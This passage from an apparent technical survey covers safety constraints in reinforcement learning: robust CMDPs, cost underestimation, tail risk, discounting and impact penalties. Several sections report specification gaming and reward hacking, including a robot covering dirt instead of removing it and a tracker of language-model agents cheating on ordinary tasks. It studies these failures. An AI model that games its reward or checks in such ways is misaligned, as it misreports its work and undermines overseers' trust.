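The robust CMDP, from operations research, formalizes the same idea. The designer lists a set of cost functions that might be correct and looks for the policy that earns the most reward while staying within the budget under all of them. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes Under Uncertain Running Costs and Transition Probabilities* (Varagapriya, 2024) solves this problem for known dynamics. When linear inequalities describe a bounded set of possible costs, the robust problem is still a linear program. With an ellipsoidal set, it becomes another standard kind of convex problem.

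The problem stays manageable because a policy's total cost is linear in the cost function. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same property for uncertain rewards. When there are finitely many possible reward functions, a linear program with one extra inequality for each function finds the policy with the best worst case. In a robust CMDP, each possible cost function adds one budget inequality. If the designer knows only a separate cost range for each state and action, the worst case is the top of every range. The robust problem is then an ordinary CMDP with those maximum values as its costs, which is how the provisional charge on route C works.

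A designer who knows how the possible errors are related can get a higher reward. Suppose there are two laboratory routes, C and D, each with a reward of 9, and exactly one of the laboratories contains a fragile experiment. Treating both routes as harmful again gives a reward of 6.8. The robust policy uses C and D on 20% of trips each and A on the remaining 60%. Its reward is 7.2, and its true harm is 0.2 whichever laboratory contains the experiment.

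The robot can't learn which route is harmful by trying both, because no sensor records the damage. Grand-Clément describes a similar case in which one of two actions always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the agent can't see its rewards, it does best to choose each action half the time, which guarantees an expected return of 5 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it can see them, it can try one action at random and switch if the reward is 0, for an expected return of 9.5. Learning which route is harmful would likewise require adding a sensor or inspecting the laboratory.

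Guarding against every possible cost can be too cautious when some possibilities are very unlikely. Varagapriya also studies chance constraints, which require the policy to stay within the budget with a chosen probability when the costs are random. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 5% chance that route C is harmful. The robot may use C freely if the constraint has to hold with 90% probability, but has to treat C as harmful if the required probability is 99%. The thesis also covers designers who have only partial information about the average and spread of the costs. All these methods still require someone to suspect that vibration could matter to the laboratory, because a designer who never thought about vibration would give that harm a probability of zero.

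A method described as "robust" in a paper's title may therefore still fail when the cost function is wrong. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025), for example, considers uncertainty about the transition probabilities. A robot trained this way might stay within its budget on both slippery and dry floors, yet ruin the experiment on either because its cost function is wrong. Ordinary linear programs protect against neither wrong costs nor wrong transition probabilities. Varagapriya, Singh and Lisser (2025), in *Convex Approximations of Random Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the standard program finds an optimal policy when both are exactly known.

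### The need for a safe fallback

The provisional charge works in the example because someone has already checked route A. If nobody had, all three routes would cost 1 and no policy could meet a budget of 0.2. The designer would have to check at least one route before the robot could move.

Methods that guarantee no violations during learning similarly need a starting policy that is known to be safe. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), which covers learning with an unknown safety cost, the agent can avoid all violations with high probability if it starts with a policy it knows to be strictly safe, meaning that the policy's expected cost is below the budget. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the guarantee is that total violation stays bounded. The main algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026)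 also start with a safe policy whose costs are known. An extension does not require known costs, since the agent can estimate them by running the policy repeatedly.

That estimate depends on what the sensors record. If the fallback policy crosses the laboratory and the sensors don't record the harm, a thousand runs will still give an average cost of zero, because repetition corrects only random measurement errors.

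*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) aims to satisfy the constraint with high probability throughout learning, although the agent doesn't know the costs in advance. More observations improve the agent's estimate of the specified cost function c, but they can't correct c if it is wrong.

### Estimated costs

Even if c equals h everywhere, a constraint can guarantee less than the designer expects, partly because the algorithm uses an estimate of the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an exact value would require averaging over infinitely many runs, so its experiments use a finite number.

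Many algorithms train a neural network, called a cost critic, to predict the future cost of each action. Sampling error can make these predictions too high or too low, but Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found that they are often too low. When the policy exceeds its budget, the algorithm favours actions with low predicted costs, and some of those predictions are low only because of noise. Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 5, and each prediction is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the other, so it averages 4.5.

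Gao and colleagues compared the cost critics' predictions with average discounted costs over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low for both algorithms they tested, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and a Lagrangian method. Actions with high rewards and high costs can then look safe, and the policy chooses them more often.

Their remedy, another form of pessimism, is to store states where the agent recently incurred a cost and add an extra cost to similar states. In their experiments, this greatly reduced violations while keeping performance close to that of other methods. But the algorithm stores a state only if its recorded cost is positive, so it corrects underestimates of c but adds no cost for a hazard that c omits.

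### Averages that hide bad episodes

Even when the average cost is correct, it can include rare episodes with very high costs. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100 and none in the rest meets an average budget of 1, just as a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode does.

Because costs are never negative, a limit on the mean cost also limits high-cost episodes, though often too loosely to be very reassuring. If the mean is at most 25, no more than one episode in ten can have a cost of 250 or more, since those episodes alone would otherwise push the mean above 25. Similarly, the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall mean.

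Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25. They then averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. Across five standard algorithms and three navigation tasks, this average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

On the simplest of the three tasks, policies trained with CPO had a mean cost of 19, which is within the budget, but their worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Three other algorithms exceeded the budget, with mean costs of 47 to 52, yet their worst tenth averaged 110 to 134. Anyone choosing by mean cost would pick CPO, although its worst episodes had higher costs. CPO also earned a return of 2.9, compared with more than 25 for the other three.

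Tetteh and Fleming then tried to control the worst episodes directly. One approach told the agent how much of its budget remained, and another based the multiplier on the costliest recent episodes. In navigation tasks with many hazards, stronger constraints drove the return towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost above about 130. But on the two tasks with the worst initial results among those where robots had to run below a speed limit, training with a lower budget was enough to control the costly episodes without losing the return.

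They suggest that the difference depends on how often a policy can produce an episode that is both safe and successful. A running robot can do this regularly, whereas the navigating robot's safe episodes were either rare or unsuccessful. They have limited evidence for this explanation and do not claim to have isolated the cause. Still, the results show that a designer can't assume a tighter budget will remove rare disasters, even when the cost function is the one used to judge the outcome.

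Stricter constraints are available, but Wachi and colleagues warn that requiring safety with probability 1 usually lowers the reward. A stated probability also does not always refer to individual episodes. A theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* holds with probability 1 − 2δ, which is 99% if δ is 0.005. This is the probability that the expected cost stays within the budget for every policy the algorithm selects, not the share of episodes that stay within the budget.

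### Discounting late harms

Because discounting shrinks late costs, a policy can satisfy its constraint and still do harm forever. Suppose a robot does no harm for 500 steps and then one unit of harm at every step after that. With γ = 0.99, harm at step 500 has a weight of about 0.0066, so the discounted total is 0.0066 / (1 − 0.99), or about 0.66, which is within a budget of 1.

Requiring the discounted total cost to stay within the budget in every episode does not solve this problem. Wachi and colleagues show how to rewrite such a requirement as a limit on the cost of each step, equal to the remaining budget divided by the discount factor for that step. If the budget is 1 and the agent has incurred no cost by step 500, the limit at that step is about 152. No step in their model can cost more than 1, so the constraint rules out nothing at that step.

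Discounting can also cause confusion about units. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their value functions with discounted costs, while the evaluation sums costs without discounting. Suppose an engineer applies the usual budget of 25 for a 1,000-step episode to a discounted total with γ = 0.99. A robot that incurs an average cost of 0.25 per step would just meet the limit, but its undiscounted total would be 250.

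Some researchers use the long-run average cost per step instead, as in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025). This gives late harms the same weight as early ones and would catch the robot that turns harmful after 500 steps. But a single accident, however serious, does not affect an average over unlimited time. A designer concerned about both kinds of failure needs more than one constraint. *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains* (2000) examines how solutions to the discounted problem approach those of the average-cost problem.

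### Errors in the budget

A wrong budget usually has more predictable consequences than a wrong cost function. If c equals h, a budget that is too high by 0.1 allows at most 0.1 more harm than the designer intended. In the three-route example with correct costs, raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the harm to 0.3 and the reward from 6.8 to 7.2. This gain of 0.4 equals the multiplier of 4 times the 0.1 increase in the budget. In *Sensitivity analysis and optimal ultimately stationary deterministic policies*, Iyer and Hemachandra study the general case of how the best randomised policy changes with the budget.

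The budget only makes sense together with the unit of cost. When Li and colleagues learn the cost function and the budget from human preferences, they require the learned constraint to be functionally equivalent to the true one, not numerically identical. Doubling every cost and the budget leaves the set of feasible policies unchanged. If a software update makes the bumper count each contact twice and nobody changes the budget, the constraint becomes twice as strict. If the update makes it count only every second contact, the robot can cause twice as much harm and stay within the budget.

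### Changes in where episodes start

The expected cost is also an average over starting states. A policy can satisfy its constraint in testing and break it in use simply because more episodes begin somewhere dangerous. The two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this. An agent that starts on the left can stay there or move right, and an agent that starts on the right must stay. Only the first step counts. The constraint signal is −1 for moving right, 0 for staying on the left and +1 for staying on the right, and its average must be at least 0.

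Moving right earns more reward, so the best policy does it as often as the constraint allows. If β is the share of episodes that start on the left and p is the probability of staying there, the average constraint signal is

β(p − 1) + (1 − β)

With β = 0.6, the policy has to stay on the left with probability p of at least 1/3, and p = 1/3 gives an average of exactly 0, the required minimum. If 80% of episodes later start on the left, the same policy averages 0.8 × (−2/3) + 0.2, or about −0.33, so it violates its constraint even though the agent, the signal and the required minimum have not changed.

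The policy was never satisfactory for episodes that start on the left, where it averaged −0.67 from the beginning, but the harmless episodes that start on the right offset them in the overall average. If each episode involves a different patient or street, a designer may not want one group's safety to offset another group's harm. A separate constraint for each starting state prevents this, but here it would forbid moving right altogether.

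A less drastic option is to plan for a range of starting shares. If the designer expects β to be no higher than 0.8, setting p to 0.75 satisfies the constraint throughout that range. If β is 0.6, this choice lowers the expected reward from 0.80 to 0.55.

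## How agents exploit what the cost function fails to penalise

A gap in the cost function is most dangerous when the unrecorded harm also increases reward, as it did on the delivery robot's route through the laboratory. Training then moves the policy towards the gap, even though the agent is never told about it. This is specification gaming, or scoring well on the stated objective or constraint in a way the designer did not intend.

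The best-known examples of this kind of exploit involve rewards rather than costs. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn extra points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent on the game score because they expected a high score to mean a good race. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the exploit depended on the course as well as the reward, because it required a lagoon and reappearing targets. Similarly, a cost function that works well in one building can fail in another.

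Agents built on current language models also game their tasks. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%. The estimates are rough; for example, Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also include only cheating that the tests can recognise.

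### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Switching from π to π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂. If no pair of policies has this property, the reward functions are unhackable.

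The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* paraphrases the definition, treating hackability as a property of a single reward function, and adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree. In the original definition, hackability depends on two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies. An example from Skalse and colleagues helps show that the choice of policies matters a great deal.

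Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and every policy either cleans a given room or leaves it alone. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. These two reward functions are unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A policy with a higher proxy reward must clean at least one more of the two counted rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most 1.

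The same reward functions become hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the second earns more true reward, 1.5 to 0.6. This can happen because randomising allows two policies to differ only slightly on the proxy, so the true reward for cleaning the kitchen can outweigh the difference.

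Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return. Apart from these two uninteresting cases, a proxy that leaves something out will therefore rank some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

The proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure, which gives the share of time a policy spends in each state and action. If we treat these shares as coordinates, each policy is a point, and all the policies with the same return under a given reward function lie on a flat surface. Two reward functions each have such a surface through the point of any policy that sometimes tries every action. If the surfaces cross, they divide the nearby space into four wedges, and in one of these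 the first return is higher than the original policy's and the second is lower. Small changes to the policy can move its point in any direction that the environment's dynamics allow, so some policies lie in that wedge. The surfaces fail to cross only if they coincide, and then the two reward functions either agree on every comparison between policies or disagree on every one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing gradients, the directions in which each return rises fastest. If the two gradients don't point the same way, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. This argument holds even if the return isn't linear, so it also applies to an agent that plans with an incorrect model of how its actions affect the world.

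Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered, because each set leaves room for small changes in every direction. With a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies somewhat differently and still distinguishes between some of them, provided that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this last condition, which was missing from the original statement. With only two policies, for instance, any proxy that ranks one above the other must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

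The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a list. This helps little in a CMDP, because the best feasible policy may have to randomise, as it did for the can-collecting robot.

### Training cost and true harm

The theorem is about rewards, so applying it to costs requires a short inference. If the first reward is −c and the second is −h, where c is the training cost and h is the true harm, then a lower cost or harm counts as a higher reward. The theorem then implies that some policy has a lower training cost but a higher true harm than another, unless c and h rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy.

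The three rooms illustrate this if the robot scratches floors instead of cleaning them and no sensor covers the kitchen. A policy that scratches the attic floor with probability 0.6 has a training cost and a true harm of 0.6. A policy that scratches the attic floor with probability 0.5 and always scratches the kitchen floor has a lower training cost, 0.5, but a higher true harm, 1.5.

Such conflicts also occur between feasible policies. If any policy's training cost is strictly below the budget, small changes to that policy in any direction keep it feasible, so the theorem also applies within the feasible set. Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward, but their theorem applies to its cost function as well.

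A designer cannot, however, tell from hackability whether the limit on harm will hold. Suppose a robot's training cost is 1 for any contact, while the true harm is 1 for a collision and 0.5 for a graze. A policy that averages one collision has a lower training cost than a policy that averages 1.5 grazes (1 against 1.5) but a higher true harm (1 against 0.75). The two functions are therefore hackable, yet the training cost is never below the true harm, so any feasible policy also keeps the true harm within the budget. Now suppose all contacts are equally harmful and the robot's bumper misses half of them at random. The training cost then ranks policies exactly as the true harm does, so the two are unhackable, but the true harm can reach twice the budget.

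The theorem also does not predict that training will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts conflicts that no learning algorithm is likely to encounter. In a CMDP, the likely trouble comes from policies that combine high reward with low training cost and high true harm. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. They also describe cases where the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. Such collapses are another reason to recheck the cost function on the trained policy.

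### A robot that covers dirt

In most reported cases of specification gaming, researchers discovered the exploit afterwards and couldn't measure exactly how far the specified objective differed from the intended one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small environment in which this difference is known. The flaw in this environment is in the reward, and the cost function is an attempt to repair it.

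A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid in which four cells contain dirt and one holds a disposal bin. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover the dirt in its cell with a rug. Vacuuming picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot must empty into the bin before picking up another. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, but it cannot tell covered dirt from an empty cell. This count is the proxy reward, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin, at most four.

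Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered all the dirt earned a proxy reward of 24.0 and a true reward of 0, while the policy that delivered it earned 23.9 and 3.6. The sensor reading alone therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the policy that delivered the dirt.

Osei then trained two agents with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action. Both received a reward whenever the sensor count rose, and some extra guidance towards dirt and the bin. The second agent also incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another if it was still carrying dirt when the 40-step episode ended. Osei multiplied these costs by a fixed 2 and subtracted them from the reward. Ignoring the guidance, the second agent therefore received 1 − 2 = −1 for covering a unit of dirt and 1 for picking it up and delivering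 it.

| Result of the final policy | Sensor reward only | With the two costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times it covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor readings are identical, but only the agent with costs put any dirt in the bin, and it delivered just half of the dirt.

### Proxy equals true reward plus cost

Osei also proves an exact relation between the three totals. In every episode, whatever the policy,

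gain in proxy reward = true reward + total cost

The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode.

| What happens to the unit | Gain in proxy reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot picks it up and delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up but does not deliver it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the first number is the sum of the other two. A unit the robot never touches adds zero to all three totals. Adding the four units gives the identity, so the cost measures exactly how far the sensor overstates the robot's work.

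Capping the total cost of each episode would give a stronger guarantee than limiting expected cost. If the software ends an episode or blocks certain actions so that the total cost can never exceed K, the identity implies that the true reward in every episode is at least the gain in proxy reward minus K. For example, if the sensor count rises by 3 and K is 1, the robot must have delivered at least 2 units. The guarantee does not make the robot clean, since a robot that stands still all day has no cost and no gain. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap and leaves that to future work.

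### An incomplete list of exploits

The identity holds because the designer knew both ways to raise the sensor count without delivering dirt, and gave each one a cost equal to its effect on the count. If the designer had thought of covering but not of undelivered dirt, the cost in the last row of the table would be 0. The robot could then pick up one unit and keep it until the episode ended, for a proxy gain of 1 and no true reward. Even a cap of zero on the cost would not prevent this, and the guarantee would wrongly imply one delivery.

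This error can't exceed one unit per episode, but only because the robot can't carry more. With a bag that holds four units, it could pick up all the dirt and deliver none, for a proxy gain of 4, a cost of 0 and a true reward of 0. Even if the missing cost were restored, the identity still wouldn't always hold, because ending the episode with a full bag would add a cost of only 1. Osei notes that the proof depends on the one-unit limit and may not hold in other environments.

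A third exploit would do more damage. If the robot could also sweep dirt through a doorway into the next room, which the sensor does not cover, each swept unit would add 1 to the sensor count and nothing to the true reward or the cost. The robot could sweep out all four units and reach the maximum count of 24 at zero cost, so the guarantee would imply four deliveries when there were none. The penalties would even favour sweeping, since covering dirt is now unattractive and sweeping saves the trip to the bin.

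With exploits missing from the list, the relation becomes

gain in proxy reward = true reward + total cost + units removed by unlisted exploits

The training record contains the proxy reward and the cost, but not the other two quantities. If the count rises by 4 and the cost is 0, the record is the same whether the robot delivered all the dirt or swept it next door, so someone has to check the bin to find out which happened.

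Designers sometimes block one exploit and then find another. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, agents received a reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields recover over time, so the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

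A simple fix can also be enough. An agent playing Pokémon Red received a reward for seeing unfamiliar screens, and stayed in the first town to watch animated water and flowers. When the programmer raised the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar, the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Still, Dharna and colleagues advise that new objectives "should remain untrusted" even after extensive testing, and a cost added to block a known exploit is a new objective.

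### A mismatch in the reported results

Osei reports that the identity held exactly for both trained agents, but the figures for the agent without costs are inconsistent. Its final proxy reward was 23, a gain of 3 over the starting count of 20. In the identity check, which Osei says uses the same episodes, the gain is only 2, with a true reward of 0 and a cost of 2.

If the gain was 3, the two covered units account for only part of it, so the robot must also have picked up a third unit and kept it. The cost should then be 3, and the identity becomes 3 = 0 + 3. If the gain was 2, the final proxy reward should be 22, and the identity is 2 = 0 + 2. The identity holds in both cases because it follows from the rules of the environment.

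The mismatch affects the claim that this agent discovered both exploits unaided. Only a gain of 3 would show that its final policy used undelivered dirt as well as covering, because covering alone is enough to explain a gain of 2.

The figures for the agent with costs are consistent, with a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Since this agent never covered any dirt, its cost must have come from a unit it was still carrying at the end. Yet Osei describes the final policy as entirely free of abandoned dirt. The costs stopped the agent from covering dirt but did not eliminate the other behaviour they were meant to discourage.

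Osei blames the unfinished cleaning on inefficient navigation, such as moving back and forth near the edges of the grid. The penalty's timing may also have contributed. The agent gains 1 immediately for picking up dirt, but the penalty of 2 for not delivering it comes only at step 40. With the discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts as 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. When the agent is at least that far from the end, picking up a unit and never delivering it therefore has a slightly higher discounted return than leaving it on the floor. The network's inputs describe the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time, so the agent can't tell when an episode is about to end.

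### Demonstrations, layout and multiplier

The costs may not fully explain the two deliveries. An untrained robot can easily cover dirt by chance, but it is unlikely to get from dirt to bin that way. Osei therefore recorded 20 episodes of genuine cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in memory, and the agent's true reward then fell back towards that of the agent without costs. This suggests that the costs alone were not enough. The agent with costs also trained for 800 episodes, while the agent without them trained for 500.

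A fairer test would train one agent with demonstrations but no costs and another with costs but no demonstrations, for the same number of episodes. If demonstrations alone produced two deliveries, the experiment would provide little evidence of how well a cost can correct a flawed reward.

Both agents trained and finished on a single layout, with the dirt, the bin and the starting position always in the same places. The comparison of hand-written policies shows that the sensor's flaw exists on other layouts, but Osei does not claim that the trained agent would clean those layouts without exploiting it.

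The multiplier also stayed at 2 throughout training, and the agent had no budget to meet, so the experiment tested a fixed penalty on known exploits rather than a constraint. The penalty worked against covering because 2 is greater than the immediate gain of 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, covering a unit would still have given the agent a net gain of 0.5, even though the cost function recorded every rug.

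## Side effects and harms that no cost term records

An agent can also do harm that earns it no reward and that its cost function does not record. The remedy depends on why the cost function omits the harm. If a robot's state includes a vase but the cost function has no term for breaking it, the designer can add one. If an overdose depends on earlier doses that the state leaves out, the designer has to add those doses to the state before writing a cost term. If the robot leaves a tap running and the water reaches the flat downstairs an hour after the episode ends, the designer needs a wider model or a separate check, because the current model includes neither the flat nor anything that happens after the episode.

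### Two histories with the same cost

Suppose a hospital robot hands out painkillers, and its state contains only the patient's pain score. Four doses a day are safe, but a fifth causes 1 unit of harm. Two patients report the same pain score, and the robot gives each a dose.

| Doses earlier that day | State | Action | True harm h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pain score 6 | Give a dose | 0 |
| 4 | Pain score 6 | Give a dose | 1 |

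As in the example of the two hot machines, the cost function must return the same number k in both cases. It is wrong by k in the first and by 1 − k in the second. The sizes of these errors add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Setting k to 1 never understates the harm, but it penalizes the robot for treating a patient who could safely take the dose.

The designer might instead set k to the average harm in past records. If one in ten of these doses was a fifth dose, k is 0.1, and the total cost matches the total harm in those records. But a new policy may give painkillers more freely, so that half of these doses are fifth doses. The true harm then averages 0.5 per dose, while the cost is still 0.1. The average is correct only for policies that produce the same mix of histories as the records.

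Adding the number of doses in the past 24 hours to the state solves the problem. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same method for a constraint on a whole trajectory. Extra state variables store the relevant history, and the constraint becomes a sum of costs for individual steps. This works if the designer knows which part of the history matters. Otherwise an algorithm can try to learn a summary of the history from labelled episodes, as Low and Kumar do.

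The risk of a software agent's action can also depend on what happened before it. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) tests business agents on episodes whose last action looks harmless by itself and is recognizable as risky only to someone who reconstructs the state of the environment. Because the episodes were written to have this property, the benchmark doesn't measure how often such risks arise in ordinary work.

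### Harm outside the model

A longer history would not help with the running tap, because no sensor records the flat downstairs. A separate problem is that training adds up costs only until the last step of the episode, so it leaves out any later damage, however serious. The designer can let the simulation run on after the robot has finished, but someone still has to model the flat or ask the neighbours about the damage.

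In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues compare side effects to externalities, economists' term for effects on people outside a transaction. On this view, the aim is to avoid harming other people's interests, so there is no need to prevent a side effect that everybody likes. A cost function that covers only the robot and its owner leaves out everyone else's interests.

### The side-effects problem

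Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer could penalise that, but the robot might also short-circuit a socket or scrape the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A reward that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest.

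"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests looking for a general solution to side effects, since different tasks often have similar ones. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The paper also predicts that side effects will be harmful on average, because they disrupt surroundings that people have already arranged to suit themselves.

One proposal is to penalise an agent's impact on its environment, or to give it a limited "budget" of impact, but this requires a definition of impact. The distance between the current state and the starting state is a poor measure, because an agent that minimises it will resist all change, including changes that other people make. Empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent can control its future, can also understate impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment,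 because the agent can only press it or leave it alone.

### Two impact penalties on one grid

Later researchers defined impact as a change in what the agent can still do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Let ρ(s, y) be the highest probability of ever reaching state y from s. Relative reachability is the average loss over all |S| states:

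d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max( ρ(s′, y) − ρ(s, y), 0 )

A discounted version also counts the extra time needed to reach a state, so it penalises some reversible moves.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected discounted reward for goal i after action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) is

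penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Turner and colleagues divide this by a scaling term, usually Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply the result by a weight λ and subtract it from the reward.

We can calculate both penalties, without the scaling, on a grid with two rows of three cells. The top row contains the robot's starting cell, a vase and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The robot can reach the goal in two moves by going through the vase, which breaks it, or in four by going around it.

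A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can't enter the vase's cell without breaking it, so there are 5 states with an intact vase and 6 with a broken one. At the start the robot can reach all 11. After breaking the vase it can no longer reach the 5 intact-vase states, so the relative reachability penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. Going around the vase has no penalty, because the robot can undo each move.

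For AUP, suppose one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving into the vase is worth only the 1 for the current step, so the penalty is 9. Another auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in the bottom-left corner, directly below the start. Waiting one step before going there is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, and moving into the vase's cell first is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, a difference of 0.81. Adding up the penalties for all the moves gives these totals.

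| Penalty for the whole route | Through the vase | Around the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, compared with skipping each move | 0.45 | 0 |
| AUP, goal of keeping the vase intact | 9 | 0 |
| AUP, goal of standing in the corner | 1.54 | 3.34 |

If standing in the corner is the only auxiliary goal, the robot gets a lower penalty for breaking the vase than for taking the longer route around it, because the longer route moves the robot more and breaking the vase doesn't affect that goal.

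Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards at random, and in one of their small environments five were enough. A calculation on the grid suggests why. If a reward function gives each of the 11 states a random value, the vase is intact in the highest-valued state with probability 5/11. Breaking the vase then makes that state unreachable, which matters a great deal when γ is close to 1. With five such reward functions, the chance that the vase is broken in the highest-valued state of every one is (6/11)⁵, or about 5%.

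### A budget for impact

Either penalty can serve as the training cost in a CMDP, with a budget d on its expected total. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the weight λ on a penalty can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. Choosing a budget makes that constraint explicit.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per move, so it earns 8 by going through the vase and 6 by going around. With both auxiliary goals, the AUP cost is 10.54 for going through the vase and 3.34 for going around. A budget of 3.34 keeps the vase safe, but a budget of 5 allows the robot to break it in 23% of episodes because the constraint limits only the average cost. With the corner goal alone, the route through the vase earns more and has a lower AUP cost, so the robot never goes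 around, whatever the budget.

Nobody has an intuitive sense of how much 5 units of lost attainable utility is, and some tasks require some damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid it. A budget for side effects can allow the broken eggs, but the agent may use the same allowance to cause other damage.

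*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes how Saisubramanian and colleagues reverse the problem. Their method gives the task priority, then reduces side effects as far as it can within a slack, the loss of task performance that the designer will accept. In the grid, a slack of 2 is enough to save the vase. A designer may find it easier to say how much longer a delivery can take than to set a limit on impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes another method, which automatically adjusts the penalty weight to meet a target rate of bad outcomes but has to observe those outcomes.

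### Interference and the choice of baseline

A common objection to impact penalties is that they can give an agent a reason to interfere with events it did not cause. The size of this problem depends on the baseline used to measure impact, and each of the usual baselines has a known failure.

| The penalty compares the world with | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The robot takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
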